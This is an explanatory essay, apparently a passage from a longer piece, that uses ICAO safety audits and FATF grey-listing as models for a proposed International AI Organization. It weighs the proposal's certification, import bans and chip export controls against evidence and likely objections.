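An American inspector can examine a foreign airliner at the gate in Chicago but can't see how mechanics overhauled it last winter. Only the regulator in the airline's home country can check that, so other governments need to know whether that regulator is competent.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards and audits states against them. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the audits cover the laws, staff and other means by which governments supervise airlines and airports, not the airlines and airports themselves. Between 2022 and 2024, auditors drew on 790 standard questions, and a state's score was the percentage of applicable questions it answered satisfactorily, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous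 Monitoring Approach*.

ICAO leaves punishment to its members. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses countries itself and puts each in one of two categories. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country is in Category 2 if its aviation authority does not supervise airlines to ICAO's standards, for instance because it lacks the necessary laws. After the FAA moved Costa Rica to Category 2 in 2019, Costa Rican airlines could no longer start new routes to the United States (Flight Safety Foundation, *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica's IASA Rating*, 2019). The European Union goes further and can ban every airline licensed by a regulator it distrusts. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and lifted the last of the bans in 2018.

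A careful airline suffers along with the careless ones, so it has a reason to press its government for a better regulator. The damage can also spread beyond aviation. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* (Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin, 2021) models how an American downgrade in 2019 affected the industries that supply Malaysian aviation or depend on it.

### Banks and the grey list

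Money laundering disguises the proceeds of crime as honest income. It resembles a harm that spills across borders more than an unsafe airline does, because dirty money that enters a lax country's banks can pass through a third country to reach others.

The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. The FATF has no founding treaty. According to *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), it has 37 member jurisdictions and two member organisations, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its forty recommendations.

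Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe how the FATF evaluates a country:

1. At least six months before the visit, FATF staff agree a timetable with the country. They later choose about five experts from other countries.
2. The experts spend about ten working days in the country, checking both its laws and whether the laws work in practice.
3. Over at least 27 weeks, they draft a report and discuss the ratings with the country.
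4. The FATF's members debate the report and settle its final wording.

Three times a year, the FATF publishes a grey list of states that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under monitoring, and a blacklist of states that have made too little progress or will not cooperate.

Many banks build the grey list into their compliance software, so a listing can lead them to question or delay payments from the country, or stop dealing with its banks, even though grey-listing does not formally restrict any transaction. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls this market enforcement and argues that it works when investors trust the assessor and the listed countries compete for capital.

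### Have audits and lists changed what states do?

ICAO's average score rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024, based on the 159 states it had examined in that period. Of the states audited more than once, 50 improved by an average of 21 points and 39 fell by an average of 15. Without a comparison group of unaudited states, we can't tell how much of the improvement the audits caused.

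The scores for the eight parts of the audit are more revealing:

| Part of the audit | All states, 2014 | All states, 2024 | Western and Central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| Responsible agencies | 60.8% | 72.6% | 71.2% |
| Qualified staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% | 65.7% |
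| Licensing | 69.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | 48.5% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | 35.7% |

States improved most at writing rules and hiring staff, and least at making companies fix what inspectors find. The states of Western and Central Africa score above the world average for their aviation laws and far below it for resolving problems. Some of this gap may be cosmetic compliance. It may also be that governments have to pass laws before they can enforce them, and that enforcement takes money.

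ICAO also compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number expected if the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999 had continued as traffic grew. The actual number has been lower, but ICAO attributes part of the difference to better technology and other safety measures.

The evidence on money laundering is similar. Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but they note that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to assess. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, found that the FATF's first blacklist, which it emptied by 2006, produced a mix of compliance, partial compliance and defiance. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

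Davis (2024) reports more encouraging results in *Measuring the Impact of Counter-Terrorism Financing Legislation on Terrorist Activity*. She found fewer attacks, deaths and injuries after countries adopted the international convention against terrorist financing. However, she used the date of adoption as a stand-in for new laws, and governments that adopt a convention may be strengthening their police at the same time.

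Researchers have better evidence of what listing costs. Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF had grey-listed. They compared financial flows around each listing with the flows they would otherwise have expected, and looked for a sudden drop on the publication date. Listed countries' bank and investment inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, and the countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of that loss after delisting. Earlier studies disagreed about whether listing had any effect.

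Bank inflows fell more in poorer countries, by about 2.1 percent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies compared with 0.9 percent in advanced ones. Some payments may also have moved to cryptocurrencies or informal networks, which the data do not cover and governments find harder to monitor.

*Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) compared blacklisted countries with weighted combinations of similar countries. Blacklisting significantly reduced GDP per person in some of the blacklisted countries, but news of large money-laundering scandals had no significant effect on countries' economies. So a lax state may have little economic reason to improve until others penalise it.

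### The International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) for civilian AI. Their plan has four main parts:

- **Standards:** The IAIO would write minimum standards for frontier AI together with national regulators and companies.
- **Certification:** It would certify a state if the state had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them.
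- **Import ban:** Certified states would refuse goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified states.
- **Export control:** They would also refuse to sell uncertified states specialised chips and other inputs to AI.

As an example of a standard, they suggest that states license large models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A developer would have to submit its plans before creating a model, and data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The suggested threshold for models is 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's, so it would cover Kimi K2.5. The conditions include evaluations and protection against theft, but not sandboxes, which the incidents of 2026 suggest governments should add.

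In a stronger version, a state would have to write the import ban and export control into its own law to get a certificate. Each state would normally prefer that others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker. Under this requirement, a state that kept trading with the rule-breaker would risk losing its own certificate, so states would punish rule-breakers by default.

National regulators would inspect the companies. States that could not afford a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to do the technical work, but would have to impose any penalties themselves.

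*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already proposed an organisation of the same name, ideally with binding powers, but predicted that states would at first be reluctant to hand over authority. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which shares several authors with the certification proposal, had also used aviation and the FATF as models for monitoring states. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, later listed the proposal as an option for international governance and warned that rival forums could make global consensus harder to reach. Governments have not created the organisation.

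### A ban meant to change the exporter

In the chicken example, a refusal protected B's citizens whatever A did next. Now suppose B refuses a car from A because its navigation system uses a model trained in A, where oversight of AI developers is lax. The car may be safe, in which case refusing it protects no driver in B. The ban does some good only if A responds by supervising all its developers properly.

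This gives the ban a much longer reach than a rule about products or companies. Even if the careless developer in A sold nothing abroad, A's carmakers would lose customers because of it and could complain to their own government.

The carmaker could get around the import ban by switching to a model from a certified state. The export control would prevent this if certified states withheld models as well as chips, which Trager and colleagues would allow.

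How a lax state responds depends on what it stands to lose. As a hypothetical example, suppose careful oversight would cost it $10 billion a year, including the cost of slowing its developers down, and losing a market would cost it 20 percent of its sales there.

| Yearly figures | Heavy trader, own chips | Light trader, imported chips | Light trader, own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales affected by the import ban | $200 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
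| Loss from the import ban | $40 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Loss from the export control | None | $8 billion | None |
| Cost of careful oversight | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Best choice | Seek certification | Seek certification | Stay lax |

If the careless developer in the earlier example were in the state that trades heavily, certification could remove most of the total risk. If it were in the state that trades little and has its own chips, the certified states would give up some trade without reducing the risk. The FATF has had a similar experience with Iran and North Korea, which had few links with foreign banks to lose and have been on its blacklist for most of the time since the late 2000s.

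The heavy trader's choice could also change. It would stay lax if certified states bought only a fifth of the affected goods, because it would then lose only $8 billion. It would also stay lax if its leaders thought careful oversight meant giving up an AI lead worth $50 billion a year, though that fear would be weaker if its main rival were certified too.

The export control can reduce danger even if the lax state never changes its laws, because a developer without enough chips cannot train a frontier model as soon. In this respect it resembles refusing contaminated chicken, except that the careful country blocks an export instead of an import. Smuggling, domestically made chips and more efficient training all weaken the control.

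### Objections and replies

A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods, but they point out that the timber trade tracks certified wood through every owner and that developers can mark digital files to show their origin. Such tracking might work for a model inside a product, but not for one that helped to design it. The FATF avoids this problem by listing whole countries and leaving banks to treat customers from them with suspicion. Certified states could treat a listed country's goods the same way, but this would punish many companies that had nothing to do with AI.

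An IAIO also seems unlikely to refuse certification to the United States or China. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that great powers share interests in nuclear and aviation safety that they do not share in AI, and that each might use the organisation to learn the other's secrets. They suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states and leaving inspections to national regulators, so that fewer secrets reach foreigners. They admit that this would not fully solve the problem, because writing good standards can require secret knowledge.

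These concessions might persuade the great powers to join, but they would also make it harder to judge them noncompliant. The FATF rated American rules on company ownership poorly in its 2016 evaluation but never grey-listed the United States. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist the country, despite Ukraine's request. It has, however, grey-listed smaller members such as Türkiye and South Africa.

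A large state might retaliate instead of improving. In April 2025, China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of several rare earths that foreign factories need. Trager and colleagues say little about retaliation, but they accept that if one important market left the stronger version of their scheme, others might follow until that version collapsed. They argue that WTO law would probably allow the scheme's trade restrictions if they were effective, but winning a trade dispute would not stop a government from cutting off supplies.

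China would also have to believe that it would gain something from certification. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying advanced chips but not sufficient, since governments also restrict chips for geopolitical reasons. If the United States would not sell China its best chips even after certification, the export control would give China no reason to improve its oversight.

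Poor countries could lose access to chips and models because they lacked a capable regulator, even if nobody there could train a dangerous model. Monitoring by the IAIO is meant to prevent this, and ICAO offers a precedent. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its staff. But grey-listed countries recovered only part of their lost inflows, so it would be safer to offer this kind of help before imposing restrictions.

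Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could begin and admit others later. If the group left out both the United States and China, it could certify all its members without supervising any frontier developer. Its influence would depend on whether it bought enough from the two countries to make exclusion expensive for them, and on whether its members were willing to go without American AI in the meantime.
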